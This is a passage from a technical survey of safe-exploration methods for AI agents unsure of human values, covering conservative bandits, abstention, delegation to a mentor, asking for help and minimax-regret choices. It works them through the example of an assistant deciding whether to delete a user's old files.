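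Suppose an assistant handles folders for many users whose wishes vary independently. Its baseline action is archiving, which earns 5.3 on average, and α is 0.1. Each archived folder adds 0.53 to the budget. Deleting a folder that the user wanted earns −200 when the rule requires 4.77, so it uses 204.77 of the budget. The assistant can therefore risk its first deletion after archiving 387 folders. If it already trusted its estimate that deletion earns −11 on average, archiving 30 folders would be enough.

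The rule protects the total, which suits a company concerned with revenue, but the person who loses a folder gains nothing from the 387 others that the assistant handled well. The meaning of α also depends on where the reward scale starts. Wu and colleagues assume average rewards between 0 and 1. If we rescale −200 to 0 and +10 to 1, archiving is worth about 0.978, and 90 per cent of that corresponds to −15.2 on the original scale. Deleting every folder averages −11, so it would satisfy the rule.

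This exploration adds a penalty to regret of about K/(αμ₀), up to a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of alternatives. Wu and colleagues proved that a penalty of this order is unavoidable in the worst case. Doing nothing is a poor baseline here because the penalty rises as μ₀ falls. With μ₀ = 0, the budget never grows, and the assistant could not try archiving if it might end up at −1.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which every action must have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's, so the agent cannot use gains from earlier actions to offset a bad one. With α = 0.1 and the baseline still counted as worth 5.3, this would allow deletion once the assistant was about 97.5 per cent sure that the user wanted it, close to the 98 per cent at which deletion becomes the best choice.

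In tasks with many steps, falling back on the baseline may not work. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that exploring can lead to states from which even the baseline policy has trouble recovering.

### When the limit itself is uncertain

The rover's designers knew what slope it could climb, and the rover could measure the ground. An assistant that is unsure what the user values is also unsure what would harm them, so it lacks some of the information these methods need.

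| Rule | What the agent needs | What is missing for the old files |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a way back | A definition of "home" | Whether restoring the disk also undoes the harm |
| Certify similar actions | A measurable safety score and a limit | How much the user would mind a loss, and how much is too much |
| Spend only a surplus | The baseline's reward and a bound on losses | What archiving or deletion is worth to this user |

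People can supply some of this information. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate a language model's safety margin from human judgments. Raters say whether individual answers meet a harmlessness limit and compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training then maximises

helpfulness + η × log(safety margin),

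where η is a small positive weight. The second term falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the model away from the boundary. The method uses a cautious estimate of the margin and keeps each update small enough to use up no more than half of it. With high probability, every version of the model that runs during training stays within the limit.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a small open model, adjusting only eight parameters. The model's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74 without breaking the limit in any of three runs. A less cautious method reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of the model versions it produced during training broke the limit. The raters were simulated. Training for 300 rounds at the reported settings requires about 157 million judgments, which would be impractical to collect from people.

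The guarantee also requires a starting model already known to be safe and a limit fixed in advance. The limit applies to the average answer, so a model can meet it and still occasionally give a disastrous one. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) also argues that methods of this type need separate judgments about the task and about safety, whereas people's preferences usually mix several unknown aims. A user who rejects a deletion may be avoiding a serious loss or may just prefer to keep old files.

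Another approach is to infer the limit from people who have respected it. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, consider drivers who take different routes but all drive safely. Their method describes each driver's behaviour by its average features, such as speed or distance from other cars, and accepts any behaviour whose features are a weighted average of those demonstrated. If harm is a weighted sum of the features and each driver keeps expected harm below the limit, any behaviour the method accepts also stays below it. The agent doesn't need to know where the drivers wanted to go. Lindner and colleagues also proved that no larger set of behaviours is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

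Safety depends on choosing the right features. Suppose users who tidy their own disks delete up to 5 per cent of their folders, and the assistant records only that percentage. It would then treat deleting any 5 per cent as safe, even if that included folders those users had taken care to keep. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents a method that also learns unknown limits from safe behaviour, but only when the agent can observe the task's rewards.

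### Learning when to abstain

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with no mentor and no list of forbidden actions. In each round it receives an input x, a list of n numbers describing the situation, and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes a noisy reward after committing and learns nothing by abstaining.

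The most familiar input is 0, where committing has a positive reward. The distance ‖x‖ from that point measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing is *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that for some constant L and any two inputs,

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

With L = 2, inputs half a unit apart can differ in reward by at most 1. The reward can fall without limit as situations become stranger, but only gradually.

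#### Why caution is necessary but not always enough

Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every option. Liaw and Plaut proved that this can cause infinite expected regret on the first move. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖. An agent that always commits in the first round has an expected regret of at least L × E‖x‖ − 1, which is infinite if the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first careless trial doesn't help.

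Any single loss is finite, but extreme inputs can be common enough to make the average infinite. Take L = 1 and inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve with far more extreme values. Inputs at distances between 100 and 1,000 add about 1.5 to the expected loss, those between 1,000 and 10,000 add about 1.5 more, and each further tenfold range adds about the same amount.

Caution cannot help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs are at distance T, where T is the number of rounds, and committing earns either 1 every time or 1 − LT every time. Committing even once loses LT − 1 in the harmful case, while never committing gives up T in the good case. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can't tell the cases apart before committing, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of them. The distance has to grow with T because, at any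 fixed distance, the loss from a single trial becomes small relative to T when there are enough rounds.

#### The trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only near familiar inputs.

1. It draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the most familiar input and divides it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If an input falls outside every cube that touches the region, the agent abstains.
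3. If the input falls inside a cube, the agent commits unless earlier results there show that committing is harmful, even after allowing for noise and for variation within the cube.
4. Once the evidence against a cube is strong enough, the agent abstains there for good.

For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most on the order of

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

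where σ measures the noise. The first term covers learning inside the region, and the second covers good opportunities that the agent misses outside it. Both grow more slowly than T.

The guarantee takes a very long time to become useful. An agent that always abstains loses at most T over T rounds. Ignoring constants, the guarantee's first term falls below T only after about 25 million rounds when one number describes each situation, and only after about 10³⁹⁰ rounds when ten numbers do.

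The algorithm did much better in simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds. Liaw and Plaut ran each method ten times and compared their algorithm with a version of UCB1 that also divides the inputs into bins but doesn't avoid unfamiliar ones.

| Reward for committing | Inputs | Always commit | Always abstain | UCB1 | Trusted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Bell curve or Cauchy | Best possible | Worst | Good | Good |
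| 1 minus the distance | Bell curve | Very poor | Poor | Good | Good |
| 1 minus the distance | Cauchy | Very poor | Poor | Very poor | Good |

Caution mattered only when extreme inputs were both common and dangerous. It did little harm when committing was always right, because at 500,000 rounds only about 5 per cent of Cauchy inputs lie outside the trusted region.

#### What counts as familiar

Inside its trusted region, the algorithm keeps acting until it has evidence of harm. In these simulations, the region at 500,000 rounds contained about 2,000 cubes and included rewards as low as −12. The agent tries each cube it encounters at least once, so an assistant built this way would delete some folders of every familiar kind to learn which ones people wanted to keep.

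Similarity is also a poor guide to what someone values. Two folders may have almost the same name, size and age, even though one contains duplicates and the other the only copy of a thesis. The Lipschitz assumption then holds only with an enormous L, which makes the bound useless. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their algorithm needs to know L. They also acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, since a long enough future can make up for any of them, but a user who lost a thesis might not accept later gains as compensation.

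### When is doing nothing safe?

In this model, abstaining is always worth 0. One can describe any situation this way by measuring the value of acting relative to doing nothing. But capping the reward for committing at 1 then means assuming that waiting never loses the user more than 1 per round, which is a substantial assumption. If delay can be disastrous, the agent has no safe default.

Suppose the user's disk is almost full, the assistant has nowhere else to put the old files, and the user is asleep. With probability q, the disk will fill up overnight and destroy new work worth 200. Doing nothing is then worth −200q. Deleting the old files prevents the loss and is still worth −11, so deletion is better once q exceeds 5.5 per cent.

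Stopping halfway through a task can be worse than finishing it or never starting. *Low impact agency* (2023) raises this problem for any task that requires an unbroken series of actions. For example, if an assistant moves a folder by deleting each original before checking its copy, a pause may leave the user with neither the original nor a usable copy. The assistant can safely stop at any point if it instead copies everything, checks the copies and only then deletes the originals. So an agent can sometimes make stopping safe by doing its work in a different order.

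*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that inaction is often safe for a cleaning robot but likely to cause a crash for an agent driving on a highway. Experts can design a safer default than inaction, but this takes time and isn't always feasible.

A bad default can also distort how an agent judges its other actions. Some methods penalise an agent for side effects by comparing the result of each action with what would have happened if it had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. Since a crash would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that such comparisons may also make agents passive in situations where safety requires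 them to act.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses inaction as a reference point, along with Kosoy's proposal to use the expected performance of an agent that always lets a human choose. On the highway, Kosoy's proposal means comparing the agent with a human driver instead of an empty driver's seat. With the full disk, it means comparing the agent's action with what the user would have done if awake.

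## Asking a mentor to choose the action

If the assistant can reach the user before the disk fills up, it can let them act instead of guessing what they would have done. A mentor who acts directly can use knowledge that the agent lacks and would not have known to ask about, whereas an agent that only asks a question still has to foresee the consequences of its next action.

Suppose again that the user wants the duplicates in a folder deleted and the originals kept, but the assistant considers only deleting everything or keeping everything. If it asks "Shall I delete this folder?", neither yes nor no gets the user what they want. If the user tidies the folder themselves instead, they get the right result even though the assistant hadn't considered that they might want it.

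Handing over the choice also helps with hidden dangers. In an earlier version of the example, 3 per cent of the users who answered "delete" didn't know that another program needed one of the files, which reduced the value of asking and obeying to about 2.3. Suppose the assistant passes the folder to an administrator who knows both the user's wishes and the programs. The average result is 0.9 × 0.97 × 10, or about 8.7, before subtracting the administrator's time. Archiving is worth 5.1, so handing over is better if that time is worth less than 3.6.

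### What a mentor's choice teaches

If a mentor reliably avoids disasters, seeing them take an action once shows that it is safe in that situation. How often they choose each safe action shows what the person values.

Suppose a careful but unsystematic mentor archives a folder's files half the time, whatever the user wants. The rest of the time, the mentor deletes them if the user wants them deleted and leaves them alone if the user wants them kept. The assistant can infer from a single deletion that deletion is safe and that the user wants it. It learns nothing from an archived folder, since archiving is equally likely either way. If the user wants all folders treated alike, the assistant learns what they want after two folders on average, and the user loses no wanted files.

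### Kosoy's delegative learning

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) built an algorithm on this idea and proved a regret bound for environments that contain traps. Kosoy argued that people know how to avoid the traps in any task they can do, but that much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down. Letting a person act passes this knowledge on without a written specification.

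The algorithm is a cautious form of posterior sampling. Each of its N hypotheses describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves in it, and all of them start with equal probability. The agent

1. draws one hypothesis from its posterior and follows it for a fixed number of rounds;
2. finds, in each round, the action that is best in the long run under that hypothesis;
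3. takes this action only if the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise lets the mentor act;
4. updates the posterior on what happens, including the mentor's choice, and permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

In the old files example, Kosoy's algorithm gives the first folder to the careful but unsystematic mentor, whichever hypothesis it draws. This mentor never deletes files the user wants kept and never leaves files the user wants gone, so neither action is certain to be safe until the assistant learns which the user wants. Once the mentor has deleted a folder, the assistant deletes the others itself.

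Dropping unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks, because one far-fetched hypothesis could otherwise force it to keep delegating. But setting the threshold too high is dangerous. If η were 0.15 in this example and the mentor archived the first folder, the probability that the user wants the files kept would still be 0.1, so the assistant would drop that hypothesis and delete the next folder. Kosoy's version prevents any hypothesis from starting below the threshold by giving all N hypotheses equal initial probability and keeping η below 1/N.

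#### The mentor's part and the regret bound

The guarantee requires two things of the mentor in every environment that the agent considers possible:

- the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value;
- in every state, the mentor has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The second condition is mild: if every action is safe, a mentor who chooses at random can satisfy it, and the agent will end up doing much better than the mentor. The first condition is harder to meet. Kosoy proposed a similar one in 2017 but conceded that it was unrealistic for humans, because it assumes a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe.

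If the agent plans about H rounds ahead, its total regret is on the order of H^(3/4) and it delegates on the order of H^(1/4) times. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 rounds gives an average regret of 0.1 per round and 10 delegations. A horizon of 100 million rounds gives an average regret of 0.01 per round and 100 delegations.

The agent needs so few delegations because each one tests its hypotheses. Suppose it draws a hypothesis that recommends some action, while another hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action. If the mentor takes it, the agent can rule out the second hypothesis. If the mentor keeps declining, the first becomes less likely, because it gave the action a probability above ε.

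But the full bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, N, roughly as N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, three actions and a mentor who acts optimally half the time, the bound falls below the greatest possible loss only for horizons beyond about 11 million rounds, even under favourable assumptions. With two hypotheses, about 220 rounds are enough. The designers also have to fix the horizon in advance, because η and the number of rounds between draws depend on it.

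#### Dangers that the mentor can't handle alone

The assumption that a mentor avoids every trap doesn't fit emergencies in which people are already in danger. The follow-up post *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* therefore lets the mentor lose long-term value slowly until someone averts the catastrophe.

In its example, a catastrophe can strike at any step until someone enters a code of n binary digits. The mentor types digits at random but almost never confirms a wrong code. With 30 digits and a risk of one in 24 million per step, a mentor working alone needs roughly a billion steps and will almost certainly fail. Someone who knew the code would face a total risk of about one in a million. The agent starts with a fixed list of possible codes, so it can try those and let the mentor judge them. Its risk shrinks slowly, roughly as n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the bound on that risk is 43 per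 cent for 30 digits and reaches 10 per cent only at 10,000 digits.

Kosoy also considered states in which someone has tampered with the rewards or the advice. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019), the agent never enters such a state if certain assumptions hold, and even its mentor can't lead it into one. The protection against traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

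### When only the mentor sees the reward

The agent in these results observes its rewards, but an agent that is unsure what a person values usually can't. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies that case. Only a mentor knows the environment and the reward, and the agent decides in each round which of them acts. This setup is therefore a special case of an assistance game.

The mentor's choices are now the agent's only evidence about value, so the conditions on the mentor are stricter. The optimal action has to be the mentor's most likely choice, and actions have to become rapidly less likely as they lose more value. A simple model makes the probability of an action proportional to

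exp(−β × share of all future value lost),

where a larger β means a more rational mentor. If the agent plans t rounds ahead, the theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3).

This exponent comes from balancing two losses. The agent acts alone when it expects to lose less than 1/(βt^(1/3)) of the total value, and these losses add up to at most about t^(2/3)/β over t rounds. It delegates in about t^(2/3) rounds, and the mentor's imperfect choices lose about 1/β each time, which also adds up to about t^(2/3)/β. Both losses shrink to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

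#### The objection about mentors who err

A reader of the post objected that such a mentor gives every action some probability, including those that lead into traps. The agent would then have some fixed chance of falling into a trap, and its regret would grow in proportion to the horizon t. Kosoy answered that the chance isn't fixed, because the theorem uses a different mentor and agent for each horizon, and the mentor has to be more careful when the horizon is longer. The chance of falling into a trap, p(t), approaches zero as t grows, so the expected loss, p(t) × t, grows more slowly than t.

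Kosoy illustrated this with three actions. One leads to a trap that permanently ends all reward, another wastes the round, and the third earns a reward of 1. Suppose t is 1,000 and β is 100. The trap loses all the value, so the mentor chooses it with a probability of about e^(−100), which is practically never. Wasting a round loses only a thousandth of the value, so the mentor prefers the useful action by a factor of just e^(0.1), or about 1.1. On their own, the mentor would earn about 52 per cent of the possible reward. The agent can do better by watching which action the mentor chooses most often and then taking it every time, so it shouldn't delegate forever.

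The answer meets the mathematical objection, but it relies on mentors whose mistakes become extraordinarily rare as the stakes rise. A person deleting files is no less likely to click the wrong button when the folder is irreplaceable. Over a million rounds, the agent delegates about 10,000 times. If the mentor makes an irreversible slip once in 1,000 choices, at least one such slip is almost certain. Keeping the total risk below 1 per cent would require a slip rate of about one in a million. Delegation still reduces the danger, since a mentor who made every choice would have 100 times as many chances to slip.

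A mentor may also be wrong about the world. The post shows that if the mentor has only beliefs about the environment, the agent approaches the best result according to those beliefs. The agent can't be expected to avoid a danger that neither it nor the mentor has reason to suspect.

### Handing over when there is much to learn

An agent can also decide when to hand over by estimating how much it would learn. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, used this rule in a design for an agent with no incentive to seek power. The agent divides its work into episodes and gives a whole episode to a human mentor with probability

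p = min(1, η × expected information gain).

Here η is a constant that the designers choose (unrelated to Kosoy's threshold), and the information is about both the environment and how the mentor acts. In the remaining episodes, the agent acts on its single most probable model of the environment.

The agent can hand over only so often because it has a finite amount to learn. In each episode it expects to gain at least p times the information that a hand-over would provide, which is at least p²/η. The sum of p² over all episodes therefore can't exceed η times the agent's initial uncertainty. If that product is 10, the mentor can expect to handle at most about 100 of the first 1,000 episodes and 1,000 of the first 100,000. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, provided that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's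 true policy. To make that likely, they use sets of hypotheses so large that nobody could run the agent in practice.

This rule makes the assistant hand over more often when it has more to learn, but takes no account of what a mistake would lose. With the old files, watching the user deal with the folder would provide at most 0.47 bits, or 0.33 in the natural units used in the formula. If η is 1, the assistant hands over a third of the time. Otherwise it acts on the most probable hypothesis and deletes the files, so overall it has a 6.7 per cent chance of destroying wanted ones. For the assistant to hand over every time, η must be at least 3.1. The same value would be far too cautious for a choice between two folder names, where a mistake would do little harm.

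Cohen and colleagues later removed the need for episodes. Their Mentee agent considers handing control to its mentor for periods of various lengths, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. This agent did best on the grid of traps, where it also outperformed its weak mentor. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent combines a mentor with worst-case planning.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

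Both Kosoy's and Cohen's agents need a posterior over possible environments, which is rarely practical to calculate. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, relied instead on the similarity between situations. In each round the agent sees a situation x, described by n numbers, and either acts or lets the mentor choose. The payoff μₜ is the chance of getting through round t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all T rounds is then the product

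μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. A long series of good rounds can't make up for a payoff near zero, as it could if the payoffs were added.

The agent never observes these payoffs, because people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices, so being unable to see rewards does no harm here, although it makes posterior sampling fail in the bandit alignment problem.

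To use old advice in new situations, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and L is a constant. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.01 apart, copying adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

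#### Why similarity alone is not enough

Small risks still add up. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the mentor may follow any policy that satisfies local generalisation, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into f equal sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and knowing which is which in one section doesn't help the agent identify them in the others. Local generalisation limits the danger to L/(2f) in the middle of a section, and this limit falls to zero at the edges. When there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

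Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. With about 32,000 sections, it has no advice in 97 per cent of them and guesses wrongly in half of those. Each wrong choice adds a risk of less than one in 100,000 on average, but the agent's chance of surviving is only about 2 per cent. With a million sections, the danger in each would be so small that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have at least about a 61 per cent chance of surviving. The construction works because the number of sections, f, lies between the number of questions and the number of rounds.

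#### Combining a learner with a familiarity check

We can avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor's policy follows a learnable pattern. One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the possible policies allow every combination of choices. If the agent knows only that the mentor deletes everything older than some cutoff, the VC dimension is 1, whereas the construction above allows every combination across f sections. The guarantee holds if the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. If a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite, the guarantee holds without the condition on the situations.

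The algorithm starts with a list of candidate policies that approximates all the possible ones. In each round it

1. asks the mentor with a small fixed probability, and gives less weight to the policies that would have chosen differently;
2. otherwise draws a policy according to the weights and looks at the action it proposes;
3. finds the most similar earlier situation, among those that prompted it to ask for help, in which the mentor chose that action;
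4. takes the action if that situation is close enough, and otherwise lets the mentor choose.

The learner keeps the number of wrong proposals small, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each. Together they give a total regret on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, up to logarithmic factors. As T grows, the total regret and the share of rounds with a question both go to zero. Ignoring constants, a million rounds with n = 1 would give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions.

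#### From survival to reward in irreversible environments

An agent with work to do must do more than avoid catastrophe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to tasks with infinitely many possible states, where actions change what the agent can do later and nothing resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then follows their own choices. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that takes the wrong turn therefore loses almost T, instead of getting credit for behaving well in hell.

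The proof builds the guarantee through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. *From constant feedback to occasional feedback.* A standard learner expects to see the right answer every round. The agent instead asks at random in about k of the T rounds and trains the learner only on those. This multiplies the learner's errors by at most T/k.
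2. *From few errors to few catastrophes.* The agent follows the learner in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. If "familiar" means within a distance of ε, the added risk is at most L × ε × the number of errors.
3. *From few catastrophes to high reward.* Any algorithm with this protection has a total regret of at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret.

The third reduction doesn't change the algorithm. An agent can fall behind its mentor by reaching worse states or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. The protection against catastrophe limits bad actions directly, and it also limits the drift into worse states. The agent never uses the payoffs, so the guarantee holds for every suitable definition of them, and the proof can define a "catastrophe" as a departure from where the mentor's actions would have led.

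Over T rounds, the total regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. The average per round is therefore roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)), which depends heavily on n. The table uses the rates from the proof for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at random | 32,000 | 530,000 |
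| Distance that counts as familiar | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Further questions in unfamiliar situations | 1,000 | 280,000 |
| Wrong proposals by the learner | 32 | 2 |
| Added risk of catastrophe | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Average regret per round | 0.03 | 0.53 |

With one feature, the agent becomes largely independent and performs almost as well as its mentor. With ten, it asks the mentor in most rounds, and the bound still allows it to lose more than half the reward. The agent would need 10,000 rounds to reduce its average regret to 0.1 with one feature and 10²² rounds with ten, because halving the distance between examples in n dimensions requires about 2ⁿ times as many examples.

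Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with existing data so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space. For the file assistant, this data could be a record of how the user has tidied folders. They also acknowledge that the agent needs a perfect measure of similarity, which is a major unsolved problem.

Plaut and colleagues' agent also learns only to imitate its mentor. Kosoy's agent can outperform a safe but mediocre mentor, because it works out which of the safe actions is best. If a user archives everything, an assistant trained to imitate them will archive everything too, even if the user would be happier with half of it deleted.

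### When the mentor is mistaken, slow or absent

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so an agent with low regret may still share the mentor's faults. If the mentor has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period, a regret of 0.03 allows the agent an 8 per cent chance. If the mentor is sure to cause one eventually, matching the mentor in the long run does not make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better not to build an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

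A slip does more damage in Kosoy's algorithm, because the agent takes everything the mentor does as proof of safety. Suppose the careful but unsystematic mentor mistakenly deletes files one time in 100 when the user wants them kept, but the assistant assumes this never happens. After one such slip, the assistant permanently rules out the true hypothesis, that the user wants the files kept, and deletes all the remaining folders. An assistant that allowed for slips would put the odds at 450 to 1 in favor of the user wanting deletion after the mentor's first deletion, and 22,500 to 1 after the second. It could wait for the second deletion before deleting anything itself, and could still revise its estimate if the user complained.

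Mentors who choose well on their own may choose badly when they take over a task halfway. For example, if the agent has already moved half a folder to a new disk, a mentor who doesn't know this might delete what looks like a leftover duplicate. A running log of what the agent has done and why would help, but only if the mentor has time to read it.

All these models assume that the mentor responds within the round. In practice, the agent needs something safe to do while it waits, so it again faces the problem of finding a safe default. Plaut and colleagues mention a backup driver in a self-driving car as a natural mentor. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car travels 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to take over, so it has to recognise an unfamiliar situation well before the situation becomes dangerous. The old files are an easier case, because the assistant can usually leave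 a folder alone until the user has time to look at it.

Sometimes a mentor is available only after training. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for agents that have to decide when to hand control to a costly expert they have never worked with. The environment changes between training and testing, so the agent has to judge its own limits in conditions it hasn't seen. The experts are simulated, which makes them more patient and consistent than most people.

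An agent without a mentor has to either abstain in unfamiliar situations or learn from mistakes that do limited harm. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter suggest that designers could dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with the agent's performance, giving up only the guarantee of further improvement. That is reasonable while the work stays the same. But if the user changes jobs and last year's files are now needed for an audit, the assistant will go on deleting them as its mentor once did.

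## Cautious action: worst-case and regret-limiting choices

An assistant that can't defer to a mentor must still decide, perhaps before it knows what the user wants. If it chooses the action with the highest expected value, it relies on the 0.9 probability that the user wants the old files deleted, which it may have little reason to trust. Two other rules use no probabilities and compare actions only by how badly each could turn out.

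### Three decision rules

The assistant can

- *maximise expected value*, by choosing the action with the highest average reward across the hypotheses;
- *maximise the worst case*, by choosing the action whose lowest reward is highest;
- *minimise the largest regret*, by working out how far each action falls short of the best one under each hypothesis, and choosing the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

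| Action | User wants files deleted | User wants files kept | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −200 | −11 | −200 | 200 |
| Archive | +6 | −1 | 5.3 | −1 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask, then obey | +9 | −1 | 8 | −1 | 1 |

Under expected value and the third rule, minimax regret, the assistant should ask, or archive if it can't reach the user. Under the worst-case rule, it should do nothing even when it can ask. In the worst case the user wants the files kept, so asking loses 1 compared with leaving them alone. This holds even if one question covers 1,000 similar folders and could gain almost 10,000, because its worst case is still −1.

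Expected value and minimax regret agree here partly because of the numbers. If the assistant is 99.9 per cent sure that the user wants the files deleted, deleting them at once has the highest expected value. If it is only 5 per cent sure, doing nothing does. Under minimax regret, the assistant asks in both cases, which leads to some needless questions, but each loses at most 1.

Minimax regret can also permit a small gamble. Suppose the assistant can't ask but may choose by lottery. If it always archives, its largest regret is 4. If it deletes 1.4 per cent of the time and archives otherwise, its largest expected regret falls to 3.94, so minimax regret ranks the lottery higher. London's ban on impermissible gambles would exclude the lottery, and designers who share that view have to forbid deletion separately.

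In tasks with many steps, the same rules apply to whole policies. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) compared the two rules in an agent that asks questions about an unknown reward function. Worst-case policies took much less time to compute, but minimax-regret policies had far lower regret under the true rewards.

The choice of decision rule also affects what an agent learns in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. If only one maze in 1,000 has the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always runs to the corner has almost the highest possible average score, so training for expected value may stop there. Training for minimax regret concentrates on the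 mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, so the mouse has to learn to look for the cheese. Training for the worst case can fail because it may concentrate on mazes where no mouse could do well.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy close to the minimax-regret optimum must pursue the true goal almost optimally in every maze. In experiments, agents trained with existing regret-based methods learned the right goal more reliably than agents trained the ordinary way, though not always. But regret-based training needs a correct reward signal in the unusual mazes, which an agent uncertain about a person's values doesn't have.

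### Treating a stated goal as evidence

People often give an agent instructions with particular circumstances in mind. Suppose the user's disk holds only downloads, and the user tells the assistant to delete everything older than two years. The instruction works equally well whether the user considers all old files worthless or only old downloads. If the disk later holds old tax records too, the assistant can infer very little from the instruction about what to do with them.

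Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a method on this observation. They treat a reward function that a designer has written as evidence of the true one, on the assumption that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they are thinking of. Each value hypothesis w is a list of weights on features of the outcome, and its posterior probability is

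P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(κ w·φ) / Z(w).

Here φ denotes the average features of the behaviour that the stated reward would produce in the training environment, and κ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) corrects for hypotheses that would give a high score to any behaviour. If two hypotheses differ only in how they value something absent from the training environment, the stated reward provides no evidence for one over the other.

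#### The lava experiment

The main test used a grid called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward for a training map that is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps also contain 5 per cent lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that follows the stated reward literally may drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design takes into account that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training.

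That uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Maximising expected value over reward functions is the same as planning with their average, so if lava's average weight is zero, the robot will cross it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst of them.

In a second test, two sensors gave matching readings in training, but on the test map some cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot went to these cells, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements of each cell, and the cautious robot was still better at avoiding lava. All the methods did much worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target, because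 the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

#### Worse than what?

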